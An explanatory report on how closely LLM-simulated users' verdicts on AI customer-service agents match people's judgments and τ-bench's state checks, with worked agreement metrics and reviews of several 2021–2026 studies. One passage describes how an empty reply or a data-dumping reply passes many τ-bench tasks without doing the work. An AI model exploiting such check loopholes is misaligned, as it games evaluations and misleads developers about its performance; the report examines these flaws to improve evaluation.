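# Agreement between simulated users and people on whether an AI agent succeeded

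## What a simulated user's verdict is and how its agreement with people is measured

An AI agent here means a language model that can use software tools as well as talk, for example to look up an order, issue a refund or change a booking. Its developers could find out how well it serves people by having people use it and asking them. That is expensive and hard to repeat, since even the same person behaves differently the second time (Balog and Zhai, 2024, *User Simulation for Evaluating Information Access Systems*). Developers therefore often use a user simulator, a second language model instructed to play a user with a goal and converse with the agent.

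Many developers also use the simulator to judge the conversation. At the end of the conversation, or just after it, the model outputs a verdict on whether the task succeeded or how satisfied the user is. The verdict can be used as a test score or as a reward in training, and how useful it is for either depends on how closely it matches people's judgments. Researchers have measured that match in several ways, and a simulator can do well on one measure and badly on another.

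### A return at an online shop

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) is the test bed that many later studies use. The agent works as a customer-service clerk for an online shop (115 tasks) or an airline (50 tasks). In one shop task, the simulator is instructed to play a customer named Mei Davis, who wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If she can do only the return or the exchange, she prefers whichever saves her more money, and she wants to hear both amounts. The agent never receives these instructions, but it has the shop's written rules and tools for reading and changing the order database. The simulated customer opens with a request and exchanges messages with the agent, which calls its tools between messages. The conversation ends when the simulator emits a stop marker.

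A program then runs what this report calls a state check, an automatic test of whether the task was done. For Mei Davis's task, the final database must exactly match the expected one, in which the shop has taken back the bottle and nothing else has changed. The agent's messages must also contain 54.04 and 41.64, the two amounts she asked about. A conversation scores 1 if it meets both conditions and 0 otherwise.

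This scoring does not use the customer's judgment. A simulated user can give a verdict implicitly, by ending the conversation. In *τ²-Bench*, for example, Barres, Dong and colleagues (2025) instruct the simulator to emit the stop marker once the goal is satisfied, so stopping amounts to declaring success. A simulated user can also give an explicit verdict by answering a survey question or giving a rating from 1 to 5.

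A simulated user's verdict can differ from a state check. In τ-bench, the simulated customer sees the agent's messages but not its tool calls. If the agent writes that a return has gone through, the customer can't tell whether the agent called the tool correctly, called it with the wrong item number, or never called it. Yao and colleagues describe a milder failure that did occur. A simulated customer wanted to exchange a lamp for a less bright one with a preferred type of power source. The agent picked the wrong lamp, and the customer authorised the exchange without checking the lamp's features. Yao and colleagues note that real customers do this too.

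*τ²-bench*, the successor, keeps the shop and the airline with revised tasks and adds a telecom help desk with 114 tasks. The simulated telecom customer has its own tools and can, for instance, switch off airplane mode and read the phone's status bar. If its instructions are to consider the problem solved when the status bar shows a signal, it can base its verdict on the status bar, while Mei Davis has to rely on what the clerk says.

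Simulators also make mistakes. Barres and colleagues had two annotators review each conversation in a sample and found simulator errors in 40% of the retail conversations, 47% of the airline ones and 16% of the telecom ones. The errors made the task impossible in 12%, 13% and 6% of conversations, respectively. If the simulator derails a conversation, a verdict on it is poor evidence about the agent, whether that verdict is success or failure.

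### What developers do with a verdict

A simulated user's verdict is most often used as a test score. *GAUGE* (Bodhwani, Tran and Wei, 2026) describes the usual process at companies that build such agents. Each candidate version talks with simulated customers, a language model scores the transcripts, and the version with the higher score goes forward to release. The scorer is often a separate model, called an LLM judge, which reads the finished transcript and took no part in the conversation. Its score is not strictly a simulator's verdict, but it is used for the same purpose, and several studies in later sections test judges and simulators side by side.

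The other use is in reinforcement learning, where the agent holds many conversations, each conversation receives a score, and training adjusts the model's weights to make higher-scoring behaviour more frequent. The agent's policy here means its behaviour as determined by its current weights and instructions. Training changes the policy, and with it the conversations the simulator judges. Agreement with people measured on the old policy's conversations may or may not carry over to the new policy's conversations.

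Bernard and Balog (2024), in *Towards a Formal Characterization of User Simulation Objectives in Conversational Information Access*, argue that training an agent and evaluating it call for different qualities in a user simulator. A simulator used for training should act as people act in the same situation, while one used for evaluation should predict how well the agent performs with people. In several cases in their experiments, one simulator beat another on the training criterion but did worse on the evaluation criterion.

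### Whom or what to check the verdict against

To call a verdict wrong, a researcher needs something that counts as right. The studies use three reference standards.

A participant is a person who talked with the agent and then rated it. This is the closest match to what a simulator replaces, but the participants in these studies are usually playing a role themselves. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, recruited people through the crowd-work site Prolific, handed them τ-bench instructions and had them talk with the τ-bench agent as the customer in the script. Nobody was waiting for a refund. Their interface also displayed the agent's tool calls, which τ-bench's simulated customer does not receive. (Zhou and colleagues call these people annotators; by the terms of this report they are participants.)

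An annotator rates a conversation from its transcript without having taken part in it. Any number of annotators can rate the same conversation, but they may know less than the user did. In *PersonaCUABench* (2026), a test of agents that operate a computer for users with different profiles, two annotators each rated 990 outputs from 1 to 5 without access to the hidden original task. The simulated user had rated against the full need in its instructions, and its ratings separated successful outputs from failed ones better than the annotators' ratings did. So when an annotator and a simulator disagree, the simulator is not necessarily wrong.

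The state check is fast and consistent but narrow. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that passing it may be necessary for success but not sufficient. For example, the clerk could return Mei Davis's bottle without first asking her to confirm, which breaks the shop's rules but leaves the database exactly as a confirmed return would. An agent can also fail the check through no fault of its own. Yao and colleagues reviewed 40 failed retail conversations by hand and traced four of the failures to typos or ambiguities in the customer's instructions. Zhou and colleagues add that the check can penalize a valid alternative solution and does not distinguish a completed task from a correct refusal. Their survey therefore offered participants five answers on success, including one for tasks that could not be done because of the company's policy.

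The check is also not always purely mechanical. *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents* (2026) describes success on the retail and airline parts of τ²-bench as passing two rule-based tests, one of the database and one of the information conveyed. But Bodhwani and colleagues report that, for their retail reward, a language model also scores a statement once the database comparison has passed.

A false approval is a verdict of success or satisfaction on a task that failed by the reference standard in use, and a false rejection is a verdict of failure or dissatisfaction on a task that succeeded by that standard. The same verdict can be correct by one standard and a false approval by another. If the clerk tells Mei Davis that the return is complete but the database has not changed, a participant may leave content and a simulator may approve. The simulator is right if the standard is the participant's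 verdict, but both have approved a failure if the standard is the database.

### Four things that go by the name of agreement

The most demanding form of agreement is for the simulated user and a person to give the same verdict on the same conversation. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) contains a small example of how to test for this. Nine annotators read logged conversations, took the user's role with access to the user's private context, and judged whether the simulator had ended the conversation where a person would.

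Saying that simulators and people give the same average rating is a weaker claim than saying they agree on each case, because errors in opposite directions cancel in an average. A simulator that marks 30 failed returns as successful and 30 successful ones as failed gets the overall success rate exactly right despite 60 wrong verdicts.

Someone choosing between two agents may care only that the simulator ranks them correctly, but a simulator can do that and still get their scores badly wrong. Bernard and Balog give an example in which two agents score 0.1 and 0.2 with real users. One simulator scores them 0.05 and 0.8, and another scores them 0.15 and 0.25. Both rank the agents correctly, but the first simulator's scores make the better agent appear to succeed most of the time, when it is actually weak. Those scores would badly mislead anyone deciding whether that agent was fit for release.

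In the last kind of comparison, a simulator and a person each hold their own conversation with the same agent on the same task, and researchers compare success rates without asking either for a verdict. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) does this on τ-bench, using the state check to decide success for both. Some studies make the comparison separately for easy and hard tasks. A gap in success rates reflects how the simulator behaves as a customer, such as whether it volunteers its order number or waits to be asked. The gap is indirectly relevant to verdicts, because a simulator that makes the agent's work easier also produces conversations that are easier to judge.

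If a simulated user and people agree on every verdict, they also produce the same averages and the same ranking of agents, at least on the conversations tested. But a matching ranking or success rate doesn't show that the individual verdicts agree.

Some other results sound like measures of agreement but measure something else. In *SWE-Together* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, four annotators saw pairs of sessions and had to pick the one with the real user. They picked the simulated one 46% of the time, statistically indistinguishable from guessing. This is evidence that the simulator behaves like a person in conversation, but it doesn't show whether the simulator would judge the finished code as that person would. *ARGUS* (2026) reports a "false positive rate" as high as 64.7%, but a positive here is a passed state check. The figure concerns conversations in which the database ended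 up correct even though the simulated user had departed from its script.

### The measures, worked on 200 conversations

Suppose an agent handles 200 returns, of which 100 pass the state check and 100 fail it. The simulator approves 90 of the successes and 30 of the failures.

| | Task succeeded | Task failed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator approved | 90 | 30 | 120 |
| Simulator rejected | 10 | 70 | 80 |
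| Total | 100 | 100 | 200 |

Raw agreement is the share of verdicts that match the reference. The simulator approved 90 of the 100 successful tasks and rejected 70 of the 100 failed ones, so its raw agreement is 160 out of 200, or 80%. This figure combines two kinds of error, so it doesn't show that the simulator errs toward approval. Its false-approval rate, the share of failed tasks it approved, is 30%, while its false-rejection rate, the share of successful tasks it rejected, is 10%.

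The wrong-approval share is instead a fraction of the tasks that the simulator approved. It approved 120 tasks, of which 30 had failed, so the share is 25%. A developer can use it to estimate how many approved conversations are bad, but it depends on how often the agent fails as well as on the simulator. Papers often mix up the two quantities, or at least give them names that are easy to confuse. For example, the "false-accept rate" that Bodhwani and colleagues report is a wrong-approval share, because its denominator is the conversations that raters were satisfied with.

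Cohen's kappa corrects raw agreement for luck. The simulator approves 60% of conversations and half of all tasks succeed. If it scattered its approvals at random, it would match the reference on 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 50% of them. Kappa is the observed agreement minus the chance agreement, divided by the most that could lie above chance:

κ = (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.60

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. A simulator that approved all 200 returns would have a raw agreement of 50% and a kappa of 0. The earlier simulator, which approved 30 failures and rejected 30 successes, would give the true success rate of 50% because its errors cancelled, but its kappa would be only 0.40.

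For ratings on a scale, small disagreements should count less than large ones, so researchers use weighted versions of kappa. *PersonaCUABench* uses quadratic weights, so a two-point disagreement counts four times as much as a one-point disagreement.

Mean absolute error is simpler. Zhou and colleagues convert every rating to a scale from 0 to 1 and average the absolute difference between the simulator's rating and the participant's. On a five-point scale, a simulator's 4 becomes 0.75 and a participant's 2 becomes 0.25, so the error is 0.5. Because the measure ignores the sign of the difference, a simulator that is always too generous and one that is always too harsh can have the same score. To tell them apart, one has to compare the simulator's average rating with the participants' average.

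For rankings the usual measure is rank correlation, here Spearman's rho. Put *n* agents in order by the simulator's scores and again by the reference, and let *d* be the difference between an agent's two positions. Without ties,

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Spearman's rho is 1 when the two rankings are identical and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. If the rankings of five agents differ only by a swap between neighbours, the sum of squared rank differences (Σd²) is 2 and rho is 0.9. Despite this high value, a developer who relied on the simulated users' ranking to choose between the two swapped agents would pick the one people ranked lower.

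These numbers are hard to interpret without the human ceiling, which is how well people agree with each other on the same material. Bodhwani and colleagues had three annotators rate the same 150 transcripts and put the ceiling at a rank correlation of 0.85. Zhou and colleagues had three separate groups of participants work through the same 165 tasks. Each group had its own conversations with the agent, so differences between groups reflect chance variation in the conversations as well as differences in judgment, and the two ceilings are not interchangeable. A simulator that reaches the ceiling agrees with people about as well as another person would, but people who agree with each other can all be wrong about what is in the database.

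### Forerunners, 2021 to 2023

Simulated users are much older than language models. Bernard and Balog date their use in information retrieval to the 1970s and in dialogue systems to a few decades later. The idea of having them register satisfaction is more recent. *Simulating User Satisfaction for the Evaluation of Task-oriented Dialogue Systems* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) proposed it and published 6,800 dialogues from shopping, booking and film recommendation, which 40 annotators rated from 1 to 5, both turn by turn and as a whole. The annotators agreed moderately, with a Fleiss' kappa (a version of kappa for more than two raters) of 0.574. This slightly overstates their agreement, because the researchers had removed the ratings of outlying annotators.

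They then trained models available at the time to predict the ratings. The best weighted kappa on each of the five sources of dialogue was between about 0.12 and 0.17, close to chance. The rank correlations were far higher, reaching 0.89. Part of the difficulty was that annotators gave most turns the middle rating. In the Chinese shopping data, 83% of the ratings were a 3, so a program that always answered 3 would have had a raw agreement of 83% and a kappa of 0.

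The high correlations are also somewhat suspect. On film-preference dialogues, one of the simpler models had a kappa of 0.001 and an average recall of exactly 0.200, which is what a program scores on five classes by always giving the same answer. Yet its reported rank correlation was 0.707, and it is hard to see how near-constant predictions could produce one that high. These results are too old to indicate what current models can do, but they still illustrate the risk of treating one measure as a substitute for another.

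In 2023, language models with written instructions replaced earlier kinds of simulators. Yao and colleagues later cited *Unlocking the Potential of User Feedback* (June 2023) as an example of using language models to rate responses in order to train a dialogue system. In September, Davidson, Romeo and colleagues (2023) presented a simulator that needed only a goal and two example dialogues in its prompt, in *User Simulation with Large Language Models for Evaluating Task-Oriented Dialogue*. They argued that a simulator should match the success rate of people, who are often far from efficient with dialogue systems. Earlier work had treated a high success rate as the mark of a good simulator.

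Their own simulator fell well short of that standard. Eight people held 1,165 conversations with two dialogue systems, and reached their goals 56.9% of the time with PPTOD and 71.9% with Soloist. The researchers had asked them to add complications, such as changing their minds partway, so unprompted users might have done better. The simulator reached its goals 25.0% of the time with PPTOD and 23.4% with Soloist. This puts the two systems in the opposite order from the human results, though the difference is too small to support much of a conclusion.

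One of the main reasons for the failures directly concerns verdicts. The simulator tended to emit its end-of-dialogue marker after the system had met only one or two of the user's requests. With PPTOD, it succeeded 48% of the time on goals with a single request and 3% of the time on goals with five.

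## Simulators and 451 participants rating the same customer-service agent

Davidson and colleagues compared how often people and a simulator reached their goals, but did not ask either to rate the result. Zhou and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University asked for ratings in a study they posted in March 2026 and later revised. They had 451 people take the place of τ-bench's simulated customer and gave the same survey to those people and to 31 language models.

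### Who rated which conversations

The three groups of participants each worked through all 165 τ-bench tasks with GPT-5.2 as the agent, producing 495 conversations. Participants typed a stop command when they believed the task had finished, then filled in the survey.

The 31 models played the customer on the same tasks with the same agent. Eighteen were proprietary models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Nine were openly available, such as DeepSeek-V3.1, and researchers had fine-tuned the other four to imitate users or to sound human.

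The first survey question was whether the agent had completed the task, and it had five possible answers:

- no, because of a policy issue that the agent clearly explained
- no, the task failed
- partially
- yes
- fully, beyond expectations

Seven more questions covered how efficient the agent was, how many clarifying questions it asked, how much effort they took to answer, how human it felt, how smoothly the conversation went, how well the agent performed overall on a scale of 1 to 5, and whether the person would use it again. Each question had three to five answer choices.

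It matters whether the models rated the participants' conversations or their own. Zhou and colleagues state that people and models "rate the same interactions", which would mean that the models read the participants' transcripts. But another passage says a simulated user completes the survey after an interaction, which could mean the simulator's own conversation. A later test favours the first reading. When the researchers reran five of the simulators with a different agent, Gemini-3.1-Pro, every measure of how the simulators talked changed, but the scores for their ratings stayed identical to the decimal. Ratings of new conversations would almost certainly have changed the scores. The researchers may have carried the old figures over, but that too makes most sense if the ratings concern a fixed set of human conversations.

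On this interpretation, the models were acting as LLM judges when they filled in the survey. They rated the same conversations as the participants, so differences in ratings cannot come from differences in the conversations. But the result may not apply to a simulator rating a conversation it has just had. The study also had no human annotators who read the same transcripts, so part of any gap between models and participants could come from reading a conversation instead of having it. Human readers might show some of that gap too.

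### Generous about the experience, strict about the task

Zhou and colleagues break the ratings down by question for one model, GPT-5.1, which they chose because its agreement with people was close to the average.

| Survey question | Number of answers | GPT-5.1 minus participants | Share of the scale's range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the agent feel human-like? | 3 | +1.11 | 55% |
| Would you use it again? | 5 | +0.83 | 21% |
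| Overall performance | 5 | about +0.7 | 18% |
| Did it complete the task? | 5 | −0.15 | 4% |

GPT-5.1 rated the agent as natural, while the people who had dealt with it found it robotic. Its ratings averaged more than 1 point above the participants', a large gap given that the three possible answers (no, partially, yes) allow a difference of at most 2 points. On completion, GPT-5.1 rated the agent slightly lower than the participants did.

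The study's abstract describes simulated users' feedback as "uniformly more positive". These figures support that description for the experience of the conversation but contradict it for task success. A developer who uses GPT-5.1's overall score or its willingness to return as a reward will get numbers that are too high by these participants' standard, while its answer to the success question will give numbers that are, if anything, a little low. Zhou and colleagues report that other models generally follow the same pattern, but they give the breakdown only for GPT-5.1.

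I would not lean hard on the −0.15, however.

 

The average difference of −0.15 is small, and it depends on how the researchers numbered the five answers, which they do not report. A clearly explained refusal has no natural place in an order from worst to best. If the numbers follow the order of the survey, it counts as 1, below an outright failure. Suppose the agent rightly refuses a refund and explains why, the participant answers "yes", and GPT-5.1 picks the policy answer. The difference is 3 points, so one such conversation in twenty would be enough to produce the average of −0.15. GPT-5.1 would then look stricter than the participants when it had only described the outcome more exactly.

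An average this close to zero can also result from many false approvals and false rejections that cancel out. The standard here is the participants' opinion, so GPT-5.1 underestimated how often participants believed that the task had succeeded, although Zhou and colleagues write that models underestimate "actual task success".

### Newer models do not rate more like people

To compare all 31 models, Zhou and colleagues convert the mean absolute error across the survey into a score out of 100, where 100 means a model's answers matched the participants' exactly. GPT-5.1 scores 72.1, so its answers were off by 28% of the scale on average. Scores range from 61.6 to 78.3. Three of the four models fine-tuned to imitate people score lowest, and the 27 general-purpose models all score between 68.8 and 78.3.

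The researchers also average six scores into a composite index. Four describe how the simulated customer talks, one compares the agent's success rates with simulated and real customers, and only one concerns the ratings.

| Rater | Agreement of ratings | Composite index |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 78.3 | 61.8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 76.7 | 73.7 |
| GPT-5 | 74.5 | 72.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 74.3 | 76.0 |
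| GPT-3.5-turbo | 73.9 | 62.1 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 73.4 | 59.2 |
| GPT-5.1 | 72.1 | 73.5 |
| HumanLM-opinion | 61.6 | 46.9 |
| People, against each other | 97.4 | 92.7 |

The more capable models in this set did not agree more closely with participants' ratings. Claude 3 Haiku, the oldest Anthropic model, agreed most closely, and GPT-3.5-turbo did about as well as GPT-5. Zhou and colleagues also compared the composite index with the models' standing on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on people's votes between pairs of answers. The index rose reliably with capability only in the GPT family, and that rise disappears when the ratings are taken alone. Stronger models have come out since and may do better.

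A simulator that rates an agent much as people do may not talk like them. Haiku's ratings are the closest to people's, but it has one of the lower composite scores because it talks very differently from a person. A developer who picked a simulator by the composite index would choose DeepSeek-V3.1, whose ratings show only middling agreement with people's.

A score in the seventies is harder to judge. A program that always gave the middle answer on a five-point scale would score 70 if people's answers were spread evenly over the five points. Real answers are not spread evenly, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that many of the models may be doing little better than that program would.

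The human score of 97.4 also needs caution. Taken at face value, it means that people who had separate conversations gave answers that differed by less than 3% of the scale on average, equivalent to a one-step difference on a five-point question about once in ten answers. That is remarkably close for strangers rating different chats. The spread printed beside it, ±5.0, is also wider than is possible for three scores that average 97.4 and cannot exceed 100. The human figure may compare the averages of whole groups, in which individual differences cancel, while the models' figures compare ratings task by task. If so, the real human ceiling is lower, and the models are closer to it than they appear in the table.

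### Participants against the database

Zhou and colleagues also compared the participants' verdicts with τ-bench's state check and found little agreement. Participants rated 70.6% of the conversations that failed the check as successes. They rated 33% of the conversations that passed as unsuccessful or only partly successful.

The agent passed the check in 63.6% of the conversations with people, or 315 out of 495, so it is possible to work out approximate counts:

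| Participant's answer | Check passed | Check failed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes, or fully | 211 | 127 | 338 |
| Any other answer | 104 | 53 | 157 |
| Total | 315 | 180 | 495 |

The participants' verdicts and the check agree in 264 of 495 cases, or 53%. Chance would give 55%, so Cohen's kappa is about −0.04. The overall success rates are similar, at 68% by the participants' verdicts and 64% by the check, but one verdict on a conversation is almost useless for predicting the other. The answers to all eight survey questions about quality also have nearly the same distribution for passed and failed conversations.

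Some of the 104 apparent rejections are not really disagreements. In some τ-bench tasks the right outcome is a refusal, and participants who accept the refusal can choose the policy answer. Among participants who chose it, 81% had a conversation that passed the check. Zhou and colleagues do not state how many people chose it, but they do report a Cramér's V of 0.168 between the participants' answers and the check, where 0 is no association and 1 is a perfect one. If the 33% includes every answer other than a yes, the 81% and the Cramér's V both fit about 74 policy answers, 60 of them on passed tasks. More than half of the 104 would then be people accepting a correct refusal. Even so, counting every policy answer as an approval raises kappa only to about 0.09.

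### Who is wrong when they disagree

An audit in 2025 found serious faults in *τ-bench*'s state check, so the check may not measure whether an agent fulfilled the user's request. It still has a good reputation, and *Counsel* (2026), a dataset for testing automatic judges of agents, describes it as an "objective, programmatic measurement of whether the user's request was fulfilled".

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) examined ten tests of AI agents, including τ-bench. In τ-bench, 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the shop tasks are deliberately impossible. For example, a customer may want a refund on a non-refundable ticket, and the agent should look up the ticket and refuse. An agent passes these tasks if it leaves the database unchanged, and many of them don't require it to say anything in particular. A program that returns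 an empty reply therefore passes those. On the airline tasks, this program outscored an agent built on GPT-4o, which scored 35%.

A second program, which puts all the data it can reach into its reply, passed 40% of the airline tasks and 9.6% of the shop tasks. The extra few points come from tasks that check for a short piece of text, such as the number 4, anywhere in the agent's messages.

The percentages for the empty reply correspond to about 19 airline and 7 shop tasks out of the 165, or roughly 78 of the 495 conversations. In any of these, an agent could mishandle the request, never look at the ticket, give the customer no explanation and still pass the check. A participant who answered that the task had failed would be right to disagree with the check.

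These faults all make the check too lenient, so they cannot explain the larger group of 127 conversations that failed the check but satisfied the participant. This can happen in at least three ways.

The agent may have found a valid solution that does not match the expected database, or the script may have contained an error. If script errors were as common here as in the 40 failures reviewed in the τ-bench paper, they would account for about 18 of the 180.

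A participant may also have departed from the script. Someone playing Mei Davis might lose patience with comparing refunds and ask to exchange the office chair instead of returning the bottle. If the agent does that, the participant has good reason to be satisfied, but the database won't match the expected one. Neither verdict is wrong, because they concern different requests.

The remaining possibility is that the participant is mistaken. The agent reports success and the participant believes it, but the order in the database is wrong. The interface displayed traces of the agent's tool calls, but a customer has little reason to check the item numbers in them.

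Zhou and colleagues do not sort the 127 conversations into these groups, which would require reading the transcripts. The participants' false-approval rate was 70.6% by the state check's standard, but that is not enough to conclude that people overlook seven failures in ten. Bodhwani and colleagues, who used annotators instead of participants, also found that some raters were satisfied when the task had failed.

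This uncertainty also affects how we judge GPT-5.1, which was slightly stricter than the participants. It may have been closer to the truth than they were if many of the 127 were real failures, but it was further away if most were valid solutions. The study does not compare GPT-5.1's verdicts with the state check, so we cannot tell which is the case.

### Simulated customers made the agent's job easier

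The agent, GPT-5.2, usually did better when a model played the customer. It passed the state check in 63.6% of conversations with people. Its success rate was higher with most of the general-purpose models, up to 77.8%, and lower with the four fine-tuned models. Zhou and colleagues attribute the lower rate to the fine-tuned models' trouble following a complicated script, since those models did not otherwise behave much like people.

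For example, one shop task was to return an air purifier. When the agent asked for a name, a postcode and, if possible, the order number, the participant typed only "Daiki Johnson 80273". When the agent later asked them to identify the order, they answered "I am not sure". GPT-4o, playing the same customer, answered the first request in full sentences, said it did not remember the order number, and thanked the agent at the end. The simulator took three turns and the participant took eight. Across all tasks, 29% of the participants' messages had three words or fewer, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's. People also complained more openly when the agent made mistakes, while simulators tended to suggest something else to try.

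The two effects could add up to inflate a simulator's verdicts. In ordinary use, a simulator rates the conversation it has just had. That conversation would be smoother than one with a person, and the simulator would also rate it more generously than a person would. GPT-5.1's ratings probably capture only the second effect, since it seems to have been reading the participants' conversations.

An obvious remedy is to tell the simulator to be more difficult. Zhou and colleagues tried this on 50 tasks with a persona prompt telling GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty, push back and show frustration after errors. Some habits moved closer to those of people. The share of polite messages, for example, fell from 44% to 28%, compared with 11% for people on the same tasks. Other habits changed too much or in the wrong direction. Expressions of uncertainty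 rose from 7% to 13%, compared with 6% for people, and expressions of emotion fell from 1.3% to 0.7% even though the prompt had asked for them.

The match in success rates got worse. The researchers measure it with a method from *Lost in Simulation*, which groups tasks by difficulty, takes the gap between the agent's success rates with people and with the simulator in each group, and averages the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. The average gap grew from 18 to 29 percentage points. For comparison, the groups of participants in the main study differed from one another by about 8 points. The estimate is noisy because it is based on fifty tasks split into up to five groups, so the size of the increase is uncertain, but there is no sign of an improvement. The researchers do not report whether the persona changed the simulator's ratings.

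### A language model chose which participants to keep

Zhou and colleagues used GPT-5 to filter the human data before the comparison. It scored the quality of each participant's conversation and survey from 0 to 100, and they kept only those that reached the pass mark of 80. To check this filter, one of the researchers labelled 51 cases by hand. GPT-5 accepted 36 cases, of which the researcher labelled 34 as good, and rejected 15, of which the researcher labelled 6 as good. The kappa between GPT-5 and the researcher was 0.6.

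A filter that rejects some good cases in order to let through few bad ones is reasonable for crowd work, where careless answers are common. But the criteria are a problem for this comparison because GPT-5 had to judge whether the survey answers reflected "the actual conversation experience". A participant could fail that test by being annoyed by a conversation that reads well or happy with one that reads badly. Removing such people would make the remaining participants agree with language models more than people in general do. The filter may therefore have hidden part of the gap, but it may also have removed disagreement that was only noise from careless raters. A check on 51 cases is too small to show which effect was larger.

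The participants, who all lived in the United States, were also role-playing. A person who has lost no money may forgive a failed refund more easily, or may not notice it, which could be one reason participants judged so many failed conversations favourably. The question about using the agent again was also hypothetical. None of this affects the comparison between models and participants on the same transcript, but it limits what we can infer about real customers from the participants' ratings.

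A larger limitation is that every participant talked with the same agent, GPT-5.2. The study therefore cannot show whether simulators would rank a better agent above a worse one, or whether they would still be generous about an agent that people found infuriating. The rerun with Gemini-3.1-Pro does not help, because it involved no new participants. Google Research's *ConvApparel*, a dataset of conversations between people and AI systems, is better suited to these questions because it randomly assigned participants to either a helpful agent or a deliberately unhelpful one, to record annoyance as well as satisfaction.

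## Agent success rates with simulated users and with real users in four countries

*Lost in Simulation*, posted in January 2026 and published at the ACL conference in July, compares an agent's success rates with simulated customers and with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. The study reports outcomes on τ-bench's state check rather than verdicts on whether the agent succeeded, but it is relevant to those verdicts because it shows which tasks fail with people, which people they fail for, and who is at fault.

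### Eighteen tasks in six levels of difficulty

The researchers used GPT-4o as the agent and ran it five times on each shop task with a simulated customer. They sorted the tasks into six levels by success rate, from 0% (it passed no runs) to 100% (it passed all five). For the participants, they chose 18 tasks, three from each level.

In one of the 0% tasks, a customer who has just bought a 500 ml water bottle wants to change it to the 1000 ml bottle from another recent order. In one of the 100% tasks, a customer wants to swap a desk lamp for the cheapest one available and know the refund amount. The first request doesn't look harder than the second. The levels are based only on the results of the five runs.

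The researchers recruited about 40 people for each of nine groups through Prolific, and each person did four tasks. Six of the groups were American, divided by age and by whether people mostly used Standard American English or African American Vernacular English (AAVE), a dialect spoken by many Black Americans. The other three groups were people aged 18 to 34 in India, Kenya and Nigeria. The researchers removed customers' names and hints about personality from the scripts, then gave the same scripts to participants and simulators.

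### The calibration error

A classifier is well calibrated if, among the cases where it is 70% confident, it is right 70% of the time. *Lost in Simulation* adapts a standard measure of this, the expected calibration error, into the average gap that Zhou and colleagues later borrowed. For each difficulty level *i*, let *s*ᵢ(people) and *s*ᵢ(simulated) be the agent's success rates with the two kinds of customer, and let *w*ᵢ be the share of the human conversations that fall in that level. Then

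error = Σ *w*ᵢ × | *s*ᵢ(people) − *s*ᵢ(simulated) |

Here is an invented example with three levels.

| Level | Share of human conversations | Success with simulated users | Success with people | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 20% | 10% | 30% | 20 points |
| Medium | 30% | 50% | 40% | 10 points |
| Easy | 50% | 90% | 84% | 6 points |

The error is 0.2 × 20 + 0.3 × 10 + 0.5 × 6 = 10 points. The overall success rates are 62% with simulated users and 60% with people, so someone who compared only those rates would think the simulator was nearly perfect.

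The formula ignores the direction of each gap, so chance differences also add to the error instead of cancelling out. Even a flawless simulator would have an error above zero, and the error tends to be larger with fewer conversations.

### Results with American participants

The agent succeeded 45.2% of the time with American participants, and the calibration error was 15.1 points. The two largest gaps were at these levels:

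| Level | Success with simulated users | Success with American participants |
|---|---|---|
| Hardest | 0% | 30.8% |
| Moderate | 60% | 39.0% |

The researchers conclude that simulated users make agents look worse than they are on hard tasks and better than they are on moderately difficult ones.

If all six levels have equal weight, which fits the reported numbers, the gaps at the other four levels average a little under 10 points. Essentially all of those gaps must reflect the agent doing worse with people, or the overall success rate would not be 45.2%. So success rates with simulated customers were too high at every level except the hardest. Without that level, the agent succeeded 60% of the time with simulated customers and 48% with people. Zhou and colleagues also saw higher success rates with most simulators, though their revised conclusion is only that simulators' behavior can change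 how often an agent succeeds.

### How much of the pattern comes from the sorting

The hardest level is an exception partly because the researchers used the same five simulated runs to sort the tasks and to calculate the simulated success rates. A task enters the 0% level only if all five runs failed, so the simulated rate there is 0% by definition, and the success rate with real users can only match or exceed it. Similarly, at the 100% level, the rate with real users can only match or fall below the simulated rate.

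The same task can pass on one run and fail on the next, because the models playing the agent and the customer generate text partly at random. Suppose the agent has a 15% chance of passing a certain task with a simulated customer. It has a 44% chance of failing all five of five runs, which would be recorded as a 0% success rate. If the agent also succeeds 15% of the time with real people, the simulated result will look too low, even though the agent's chance of success is the same with both. This is an example of regression to the mean, in which a group selected for extreme results usually gets less extreme results when measured again.

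GPT-4o's results on the shop tasks vary considerably between runs. Yao and colleagues report that it passed about 61% of the time on a single run but passed all eight of eight runs less than 25% of the time. If every task had the same 61% chance of success, it would pass all eight runs only 2% of the time. If it always passed some tasks and always failed the rest, that figure would be 61%. The real figure is in between, so tasks differ in difficulty, but chance also affects the results.

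More detailed figures allow a rough estimate of the effect. The τ-bench results reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' *Code and Data for Tau-Bench* put GPT-4o's chance of passing a shop task at 60.4% for one run, 49.1% for two out of two, 43.0% for three out of three and 38.3% for four out of four. It follows that after three straight failures, the next run passes about 16% of the time. Fitting a simple curve (a beta distribution) to the spread of difficulty extends this to five runs:

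| Result of the first five runs | Expected success rate on new runs |
|---|---|
| 0% | 9% |
| 20% | 26% |
| 40% | 43% |
| 60% | 60% |
| 80% | 77% |
| 100% | 94% |

By this estimate, regression to the mean accounts for about 9 of the 31 points at the hardest level, which leaves a gap of about 22. It accounts for none of the 21-point gap at the moderate level, because the agent passed those tasks three times out of five, which is close to the average. The estimate assumes that the agent's results varied about as much in this study as in the published τ-bench runs, which used the original scripts.

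The moderate level's weakness is different: it contains only three tasks. If an agent succeeds in three of five runs on each of three tasks, its true average success rate could easily be anywhere between about 40% and 80%. The 39.0% success rate with people is just outside that range, so the gap is probably real, but its size is very uncertain. The gap was also one of the two largest out of six, and the largest gaps are the most likely to be partly due to luck.

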